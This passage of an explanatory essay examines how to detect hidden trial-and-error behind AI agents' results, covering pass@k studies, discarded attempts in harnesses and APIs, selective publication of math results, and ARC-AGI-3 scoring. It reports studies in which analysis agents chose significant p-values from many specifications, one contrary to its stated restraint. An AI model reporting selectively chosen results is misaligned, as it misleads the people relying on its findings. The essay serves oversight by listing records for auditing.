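using natural logarithms. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper limit. For N = 200 the limit is about 4.3, which corresponds to a typical ratio of at most 74. It grows slowly, rising by only 2.3 when the number of attempts goes from 200 to 2,000. An observer would also need the model's own probabilities and a good knowledge of the scorer to make use of it.

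The true divergence can be much smaller. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a pass/fail checker with p = 0.5, where the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), however many attempts the agent makes. All of that divergence comes from the submitted candidate having passed, which the observer already knows. This agrees with the selection argument, in which the observer learns nothing more about N from the text of a passing candidate.

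A selected answer may not look polished. The judge who reviewed the Olympiad proofs noticed that some rejected proofs seemed more coherent than the selected ones but contained more factual errors.

### Can a weaker model reach the same answers?

The selection argument works only if the searcher's p is low but not zero. If a weaker model could never solve the problem, no number of attempts would let it imitate a stronger one. Researchers study this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a benchmark, they average pass@k over its problems.

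To estimate pass@k for one problem, a researcher runs the model n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Putting c/n into the earlier formula in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked from the recorded ones are all failures. If a model succeeds in 4 runs out of 200, the estimator puts pass@50 at 69%, while the simpler method gives 64%.

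*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much repeated attempts could improve the results of a weak model. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, with one attempt each. With 250 attempts, at least one patch passed for 56% of them, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Across several kinds of task, the share of problems solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew by a factor of about 10,000. Newer models fix most such bugs on the first attempt, so these scores are out of date.

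In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, published a year later, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to question what reasoning models learn in training. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to answers that passed an automatic check. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the base models they started from, on mathematics, code and problems with images.

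The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead with 128 attempts per problem. On one hard contest, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, did let a model solve more problems.

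If that conclusion holds generally, an observer who sees an answer from a trained model can't rule out that a base model with a large sampling budget and a good checker produced it. Later researchers have challenged the conclusion on several grounds.

A model given many attempts may solve a problem by luck. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) point to a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. The base model solved all of them within 8,192 attempts, but random guessing would almost certainly have done so too. They propose counting only problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. When they raised that share to 2.5% on a harder version of the set, the base model's score dropped sharply.

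In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that measure, the trained model they tested stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, though they checked some of its verdicts by hand.

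Luck does not explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They read the base model's successful attempts on 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of the problems. The base models also overtook the trained ones on code, where passing a full set of tests by accident is very hard.

Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, looked for the crossover in nine published models at the usual limits on response length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that support disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons. Short limits distort the results because base models tend to write more and get cut off. With a generous limit and 1,060 new problems, two small models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two larger ones did not.

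The cause was a small group of problems, 2 to 3% of those the base model could solve, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. In one example, the base model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Losses like this can be invisible in single-attempt scores. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a problem, the single-attempt score hardly changes, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces much of the loss to problems the base model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts help most.

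Some evidence also suggests that training adds new solutions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training, although the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

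In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) used a stricter test for new solutions and found very few. The study compared 20 trained models with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length. The trained models improved mostly by finishing within the length limit or by being right more often on problems the starting model could already solve. Problems the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new after further sampling or a close reading.

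The results may differ for some other tasks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search a small collection of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. An agent limited to one search can't look up the answer to such a question however many times it tries, because it needs the first result to write the second query.

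With up to five rounds of interaction and 64 attempts, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base agent 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent missed, and missed one that the base agent solved. This is weak evidence that the trained agent is better, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if each of those six questions were equally likely to favor either agent.

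Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain in *AuXSpec*, but they measured it over only four attempts per problem. They trained models, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, to write formal specifications in the proof-checking language Lean. These specifications state exactly what a program must do. On 300 test problems, the training raised the larger model's pass@4 from 14.3% to 84.3%. Four attempts are too few to show what score the starting model could have reached with hundreds.

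Both sides may be right about different cases. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically that the base model must eventually overtake the trained one if training does enough damage on the hardest problems, but that otherwise it may not. An observer therefore can't assume that a weaker model would have found a particular answer given many attempts, or that it wouldn't have. Even if a base model could have found the answer in 200 attempts, the trained model may have needed only one.

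## Recover the record of discarded attempts

A working patch doesn't show how many other patches the agent threw away, so an observer has to get that number from records. Attempts can go missing from those records in the provider's service, in the harness, or when people choose which runs to publish and which problems to mention.

### Behind the API

Most harnesses reach a model through an API, sending a request to the provider's computers and getting back a reply. If the provider draws 16 answers in parallel and returns one, the harness logs only one request and one reply. Google said after the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad that its Deep Think system explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before it answers. Even a complete harness log would not contain the solutions that such a model dropped.

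If the provider counts every sampled answer, the token count puts an upper limit on the number of discarded drafts. For example, if a provider charges for 16,000 tokens but the reply is only 1,000 long, the other 15,000 could be 15 rejected answers or one long chain of reasoning. Response time won't reveal parallel sampling, because 16 answers generated in parallel take about as long as one. A summary of the hidden reasoning is less helpful than the token count, because it may mention only two of 15 failed drafts.

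Best-of-N in the harness is easier to detect, because the harness usually sends a separate request for each candidate. If 40 requests open with the same bug report and the transcript contains one run, 39 runs are missing. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, keeps records that allow this comparison. One file records every request to the model, with the full prompt, the full reply and the token counts. Another lists every tool call, including those the software rejected, and a third lists only the calls that reached the test environment. A call that appears in the second file but not the third is an attempt that failed before it could have any effect.

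### What a long run leaves out

A single run can also lose attempts as it gets longer. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a harness may replace the older part of a run's history with something shorter, which developers call compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares several compaction methods in Pi, a harness for coding agents. By default, Pi asks the model to summarise its work under fixed headings for the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, the work done so far, the main decisions, the next steps and any essential background. No heading covers ideas the model has ruled out, so a failed prediction survives only if the model includes it under one of the others. The model also wrote a different summary each time. A popular extension called pi-vcc trims the history without a model. It keeps the user's early requests, the files read and changed,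 a few commands, and a recent stretch of the history with each tool call cut to one line.

Suppose the Tokyo agent had first suspected daylight saving, tested that idea and dropped it, and the harness had then compacted its history. The transcript might begin with the Greenwich idea, so the agent would seem to have guessed the cause at once. Compaction could also remove the prediction about Tokyo and leave only the patch, and a reader could then mistake a careful test for a lucky guess.

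The original requests would still contain the missing text, if anyone kept them. *Roller* (2026), a tool for collecting agent runs, treats each request and its reply as the facts a training record should reproduce. It also reads compaction markers and the identities of sub-agents (helpers the main agent starts) from the harness's session file, but some harnesses may not record these. Without a compaction marker, an observer can look for a request much shorter than the one before it.

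Retries may not affect the score. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to look something up, gives a model up to three tries per turn to produce a valid action. Only a third failure counts against the model, and requests that fail because of an API error never count. These rules do little harm in that study, since an invalid action reveals nothing about the hidden world, but they could hide real trials in a harness that runs code. If the harness treats a crashed test run as a technical error and starts again, the restart may replace a failed patch with a lucky one. Repeated requests with identical opening text suggest that this has happened.

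A log can also include actions that the agent never took. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records from the airline tasks in TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. To grade a run, the benchmark's software carries out the correct actions itself, and it was adding them to the same list as the agent's. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of the records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record showed the complete correct sequence, as if the agent had gone straight to the answer without a mistake. A comparison of each record with the agent's own calls in the raw logs revealed the error.

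### Choosing among runs

After OpenAI announced its gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao objected on Mastodon that such results depend heavily on the format. He imagined a national team whose leader relaxed the rules. The students might get several days instead of a few hours, or hints about promising approaches. All six might work on the same problem, and the leader might submit only their best solution. If no solution was satisfactory, the leader might withdraw the team, leaving no record that it had taken part. Students who could not count on a bronze medal under the usual rules might reliably win gold under some of these. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported score unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest.

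Defenders of OpenAI replied that most of these changes did not apply. Alexander Wei of OpenAI had said that the model, like the students, worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. One commenter concluded that, unless OpenAI was lying, nobody had rewritten the questions, intervened during the run or hand-picked the answers. Wei also disclosed that the model had not produced a solution to the sixth problem.

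The reply is convincing about hints and tools, but less so about discarded attempts. A thousand copies of a model can work in parallel during the four and a half hours that limit a student to a few attempts. Software can then choose among their answers, so a solution could be selected without anyone hand-picking it. Wei gave few details of the setup, so readers could not tell from OpenAI's statements how many solutions the model had drafted.

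OpenAI disclosed more about its entry in First Proof, a February 2026 challenge of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and after expert feedback they asked it to expand parts of a proof. The model was also still in training. It solved two problems early on and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued.

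The five proofs therefore did not come from one fixed agent making one attempt at each problem. "A few attempts" is far too few for blind guessing to produce a research proof, so the larger uncertainty is how much the people contributed. They checked the answers, but imperfectly, since OpenAI at first thought its answer to another problem was probably correct and later decided it was wrong. First Proof's rules barred human mathematical input, but Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that several entries seemed to come from week-long conversations between people and models. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could then judge "how much is human and how much is AI".

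An operator can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the failures too. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's model o3 the same code 100 times to see whether it would find a flaw he already knew about. It found the flaw in only a small minority of runs, and Heelan also reported the misses and false alarms. That success rate is now out of date, but anyone who had read only a successful run would have thought o3 much more reliable than it was.

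### Choosing among problems

A company can publish every attempt at a problem and still give a misleading impression by leaving out the problems it failed to solve. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that AI generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean. OpenAI published the model's own reconstruction of how each proof came together instead of the original reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had given the cost of its successes but not the number of problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour from a mathematics blog that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of about 2%.

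For its next release, in October, OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried. It published 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 it had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made some progress on about 9% of the problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the 4,000.

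These failures help estimate the model's chance of solving the next problem, but they are much weaker evidence of how it found any particular proof. If the model made one attempt at each of 4,000 problems, every published proof still came from one attempt. Coin tosses would correctly answer about 2,000 of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, but they wouldn't produce long proofs.

To learn how the model found a proof, an observer needs to know how many attempts it made at that problem. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But an agent can write many drafts in response to one prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If even a short failed attempt used 100,000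 tokens, 20 million tokens would cover at most 200 attempts.

OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, involved far more computing. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about a century for one agent. That is enough for an enormous trial-and-error search, but it does not show that one took place. The agents might instead have tested ideas and told each other which ones had failed. An observer would need to read their messages to find out.

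Leech and colleagues argue that the October average rules out a swarm of that size for an ordinary result. But the average may not apply to the most striking result, a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI says this theorem did not come from its standard procedure. The average also covers only the successes. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the whole project took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published result.

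Only ten of the October results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI called the summaries "reasoning traces," a label that Leech and colleagues reject because the text is compressed. For the other results, an observer can estimate how much computing the model used but can't see which ideas it tried and dropped.

Google DeepMind reported its failures in more detail in a study of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its researchers gave an AI system 700 problems listed as open in a public database. An automatic check left about 200 candidate answers, of which human experts judged 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and several of those 13 matched solutions already published. Readers can see from these counts, but not from the 13 answers alone, how much the final list depended on human checking.

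### Many analyses, one result

An agent that analyses data can run a statistical hypothesis test while searching by trial and error. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers commonly treat a p-value of 0.05 or less as significant. An agent may try many specifications, meaning combinations of variables, exclusions and statistical models, and report the one with the lowest p-value. It is then using the p-value as a checker and searching for a specification that passes.

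If there is no real effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%. Researchers call it p-hacking when someone runs many analyses and reports only the significant ones. People did this long before AI, but trying 100 specifications takes a person much longer than it takes an agent.

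In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) recorded the analyses that agents discarded. They gave each of 160 agents one of four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They also gave each agent a short paragraph stating what it believed and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 to report. In total, the agents produced 16,000 analyses and reported 160.

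In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose its final analysis. One agent with an anti-immigration belief took a negative estimate as its finding. Another, with a pro-immigration belief, saw essentially the same estimate, blamed it on differences between countries and added more controls. The second agent had a hypothesis about the cause, and adding controls was a reasonable way to test it. An observer would have to check whether it was just as careful with estimates that supported its belief.

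Readers of the final reports could rarely have spotted the selection. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reported analyses. Human experts examined 40 of them, and 78% of those passed with a majority of the experts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) likewise found that changing an agent's assigned persona or its underlying model shifted the results even among methodologically sound runs. Each of Miao and colleagues' agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone could run 20 for about $34 and publish the most convenient report.

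Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. An agent that chose its analysis without looking at the data would report a significant result about 5% of the time. The four agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The request encouraged the agents to select among results, so these rates may not apply to an agent with a narrower task. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem, because they had also used the data to decide which analyses to try.

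Gunsilius and colleagues found a way to detect the selection without seeing the discarded analyses. They reset the agent and rerun it on random subsets of the data. They then compare how often it picks the reported analysis overall with how often it picks that analysis when the p-value is at least as good as the original.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03. On the reruns, it picks the same analysis 20% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when that analysis gives a p-value of 0.03 or less, which is three times as often. If there is no real effect, the analysis should give a p-value of 0.03 or less on 3% of all datasets, but on 9% of the datasets where the agent picks it. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.09, and the result is no longer significant.

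An agent's stated intentions were a poor guide to how strongly it favored significant results. In one reanalysis of published data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant as when it was not. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, as expected of an agent that was not selecting on results.

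The correction assumes the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the data, so it misses selection by the researcher. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how people who use language models to label texts can reach false conclusions, intentionally or not, through their choice of model, prompt and settings. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who rewords the prompt, changes the output format and adjusts the temperature until a result becomes significant. Rerunning the published prompt on the same model may give a similar result, so a successful replication does not rule out selection.

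### The records to ask for

*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) lists what a researcher should keep from each run, including the prompts, the settings requested and those actually used, errors, retries, human interventions, the reason the run ended and the resources it consumed. This record lets a researcher tell a scientific failure from a broken server. To count discarded attempts, an observer also needs records that cover all the runs together.

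| Record to request | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every run started, including failures | Best-of-N and selective publication | Runs on another account |
| Every request to the model, with its reply | Dropped candidates, retries and text lost to compaction | Drafts inside the provider's service |
| Total tokens and total cost | An upper limit on the number of attempts | What each token was for |
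| Every use of the checker | How many candidates the harness tested | Candidates the model rejected by itself |
| The stopping rule, with the date someone wrote it | Whether the operator stopped early after a good result | Exceptions nobody wrote down |
| Who or what selected the result, and from which candidates | Human judgement in a supposedly automatic process | Advice given earlier in the run |
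| Every problem tried | The success rate across problems | Problems dropped after an informal trial |

An operator who will not release the other records may still provide the total cost, which limits how many attempts there could have been. Suppose a vendor says that its agent fixed the scheduling bug in one attempt, and supplies the transcript of a run that cost $1.20. The bill for the whole job was $6.00. The remaining $4.80 would pay for four more runs of the same length, but failed attempts can be much shorter. An attempt that only reads the bug report and one file before writing a patch might use 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, it would cost 6 cents. The number of attempts is therefore at most

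1 + (total cost − cost of the winning run) / cost of the cheapest possible attempt

which is 81 in this case. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, five attempts would succeed about 10% of the time and 81 would succeed about 80% of the time. An observer who assumed that every attempt cost $1.20 would wrongly rule out trial and error.

Discounts can raise the limit further. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and 40 attempts at the same bug all begin with the same text. If the repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, each short attempt costs 2.4 cents and the limit rises to 201.

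If the bill for the whole job had been $1.20, it would not have covered a second run, but the model could still have drafted several patches in its hidden reasoning. Suppose the provider charged for 20,000 output tokens and the transcript shows only 5,000. If a patch takes at least 500 tokens to write, the model could have written at most 30 hidden drafts with the other 15,000.

Test time also limits how many patches the harness could have checked. If the test suite takes 15 minutes and the only test machine ran for two hours, the harness fully tested at most eight patches. The model may have written more, but the harness could not have chosen any of those for passing the suite.

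An operator can also set a token limit in advance. *RoboARC* (2026), a benchmark of physical puzzles for robots, sends every model request through a gateway that counts tokens. A trial normally ends as a failure if it reaches 100 million input tokens or 10 million output tokens. The output limit would rule out more than 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each, but would allow 5,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each.

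### Keeping attempts on the record

First Proof's organisers changed their rules for a second set of ten problems. They ran every query themselves, allowed each system 24 hours, and accepted only publicly available systems (Moskowitz, *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*). Referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The new rules dealt with two of Tao's objections, because AI companies could no longer choose their best run or quietly withdraw after a bad one.

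The systems could still discard candidates internally. Three of the four were harnesses that combined several models. One cost nearly $4,800 in computing, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so it could have made and discarded many more attempts. The most successful system cost $3,186. These results fairly compare what each system can produce in a day, but they don't show whether the best one succeeded by trial and error.

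Researchers who test AI can also borrow preregistration, the scientific practice of publishing a plan before seeing the results. An operator would write down the problems, the number of runs, the stopping rule and the method of selection, then report every departure from the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes registering the analysis for an unreleased language model, so that nobody can try different prompts on it first. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a fully specified plan would prevent selection by the agent too, but would also remove much of the flexibility that makes an agent useful. A plan that fixes only the number of runs and how to choose among them lets the agent change its approach within each run.

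*Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an open model with 35 billion parameters, warns that a chat log is not an exact record of what the model read and wrote. Converting tokens to text and back can change them, and a harness may reformat earlier messages or leave out internal content. The Occamy developers therefore send every model call through a proxy, a program between the harness and the model. The proxy saves the exact tokens in each request and reply, the model version, the run and turn, and, when training requires them, the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

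With those probabilities, an observer could tell whether a run succeeded because of an unlikely draw. If the model gave "date" a probability of 0.6 when it named the likely fault, most runs would probably have looked in the right place. If the probability was 0.01, the run was lucky, and an observer would have reason to suspect that other runs had been discarded. A proxy can't record candidates that a provider draws and discards on its own computers, so the method works best when the operator runs the model directly.

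A notes file outside the model's context window can preserve ideas that compaction would remove. Each entry would give the idea, the prediction, the test and the result, such as "daylight saving: a January meeting should show up on the right day; it was a day late; ruled out". The agent could write the list of rejected ideas after finding the answer, so the harness should save a timestamped copy every time the file changes. An observer can then compare the timestamps with the request log to check whether the agent wrote each prediction before running the test.

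## Compare the agent with blind search and with people

Cost and request records can show that an agent made at most 40 attempts, but they don't show whether blind search could have solved the task in 40 attempts. To find out, an observer can give the same task to a system known to search blindly. For the scheduling bug, this could be a short program that changes lines of code at random and runs the tests after each change. If the program often produces a passing patch within 40 tries, the agent's success is no evidence that it tested a hypothesis.

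Suppose the program fails 100,000 times in a row instead. Its chance of success on each try is then very probably below 3 in 100,000, because at that rate it would have succeeded at least once about 95% of the time. Forty random tries would therefore succeed at most about 0.1% of the time, so the agent must have had some advantage over random editing. It could have tested an idea about time zones, or it could have been trained on thousands of similar bugs, which would let it guess well without testing anything.

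People are a useful second comparison because they can often learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. If an agent needs as few tries as a person does, it can't be relying on a long series of failures.

### A benchmark that counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games that Rodionov's and Liew's agents played, allows both comparisons. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation designed and scored the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. Each has several levels, and later levels add new rules to those from earlier levels. The Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. Companies' models play 55 of the private games through an API, and the other 55 are for an annual competition.

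The score measures action efficiency, which is how few actions an agent needs compared with people. The score for a completed level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the agent scores 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for poor play on others. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

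In practice, an agent that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 would score nothing. To save money, the Foundation stops a model on a level after five times the human number of actions, which here is 50. A completed level therefore scores at least about 4%.

The Foundation also measured blind search by having random players try every level. It requires that random play win a level at most once in 10,000 tries. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and the Foundation accepts that random players will sometimes win it. In the game ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

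Suppose a game has five levels after the tutorial and a person needs 20 actions for each. The official limit is 100 actions per level, enough for five tries of 20 actions. At these measured odds, random play would win any one of these levels at most about once in 2,000 runs, and all five about once in 3 × 10^16 runs. Luck therefore can't explain an agent that regularly finishes such games within the limit.

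For the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It therefore describes only people who succeeded, and it doesn't distinguish those who worked out the rules from those who clicked around until the level ended.

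### Blind search with a good memory

Random play is a weak form of blind search because it repeats its mistakes. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a much better search program that uses no language model. The program divides the screen into patches of a single colour and ranks them by how much they look like buttons. It keeps a map of every screen it has seen and every action it has tried on each one. If the current screen has a promising untested action, the program tries it. Otherwise it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has one.

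This program records its failures but doesn't generalise from them. When a click on a red square does nothing, the program rules out that click on that screen but will still try the same square on the next screen. This is trial-and-error search, although the ranking includes some human knowledge about what buttons look like.

Rudakov and colleagues tested the program on a 2025 preview of the benchmark with six games and 52 levels. In eight-hour runs, which allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, it completed a median of 30 levels. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it completed 19, compared with nine for a random player. On the three private games, the best competition entry that used a language model, GPT-4.1, completed five levels, while the random player completed six. A gap of one level could easily be chance, but the result shows that the number of completed levels was a poor guide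 to method, since a player choosing actions at random scored higher than a language model that was trying to work out the games.

The number of actions is more revealing. In the game vc33, the search program needed a median of nine actions for the first level and about 69,000 for the sixth. The Foundation's figures for people are fewer than five and about 50. By the formula, the program would score up to about 31% on the first level and 0.00005% on the sixth, where the official limit would have stopped it after about 250 actions. Comparisons between an agent and blind search should therefore focus mainly on the later levels, because blind search can look almost as efficient as a person on the easiest ones.

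A search-based entry also won the preview competition. The entry, from Tufa Labs, used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, and the runner-up built a map of screens. The Foundation describes both as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance. The preview ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. That strategy scores very low under the full benchmark's scoring rule.

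### Are the public games too easy?

Liew argued that simple strategies can win all 25 of the benchmark's public games. By Liew's count, a single blind action wins ten, and one action wins five more once the agent has seen what it does. Pressing one key or clicking one spot 50 to 200 times wins eight. Repeated presses of one key and a varied series of actions win the other two. If this is right, winning a public game is not evidence that an agent worked out the game's rules.

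Parts of this finding are hard to believe. Liew reports that in 18 of the 25 games, a click without coordinates crashes the game software, which then reports a win. Liew says that the agent's results did not use this fault. But a random player with 200 actions per game won none of the 25, although it must have tried the supposedly winning actions many times. Those actions may work only at the very start of a game. Liew also says that pressing one key 129 times wins ls20. Rudakov and colleagues' program never completed the third level of ls20, but it played the preview version, which may have been different.

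The warning about the public games still holds because anyone can study them in advance. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, without testing any hypotheses. Action counts are evidence about learning only when the agent has never seen the game, so the Foundation keeps public-set results off its official leaderboard.

Liew's comparison also included a version of the agent that skipped exploration. It scored zero on every game because it never made a move. Liew's harness requires a written hypothesis, and without exploration the small model never wrote one. The zero score therefore doesn't show that exploration was essential, and it doesn't measure what blind search can do. When Liew used a slightly larger model, the same version solved one of five games.

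### From under 1% to 100%

When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the private games. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which is based on a reading of 160 replays.

A model that scores this low may still be able to do more than search blindly. *DiG-bench* (2026) introduces a benchmark of text games in which the player must discover the rules. It also converts five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, so some of its trouble with the originals probably came from reading the grids.

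Memory was another part of the problem. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

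OpenAI reran the model with its reasoning retained, and used compaction instead of dropping the oldest moves. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The human average is well below 100% because each level's baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete it.

The improvement is some evidence that the model's conclusions from earlier moves shaped its later ones. If each move had been an independent guess, forgetting earlier reasoning would have made little difference. But OpenAI reported the two changes together, and a systematic searcher would also do worse after losing its oldest moves, because it would have no record of having tried them. Running the model with retained reasoning but the old way of dropping moves would help separate the two explanations.

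GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness on the semi-private games, the 55 that models play through an API. In that harness, the model decides which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction. That was the best of six runs at different reasoning settings, and the worst scored 96.7%. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

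Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected to the higher figure. The harness accounts for a difference of 37 percentage points, but it added no knowledge of the games and no tools for playing them. It let Astra keep what it had already worked out, much as a person does from one move to the next. That would help an agent that takes good notes and doesn't search blindly, but not a random player.

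The two harnesses also differ in how much an observer can see. With the standard harness, which scored lower, Astra could keep what it learned only by writing it in visible notes. With the other, much of what it learned stayed in hidden reasoning that even ARC Prize could not read.

Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserves reasoning. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had described this score in November as the first of its kind. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition, in which systems run without internet access, with 72.56%.

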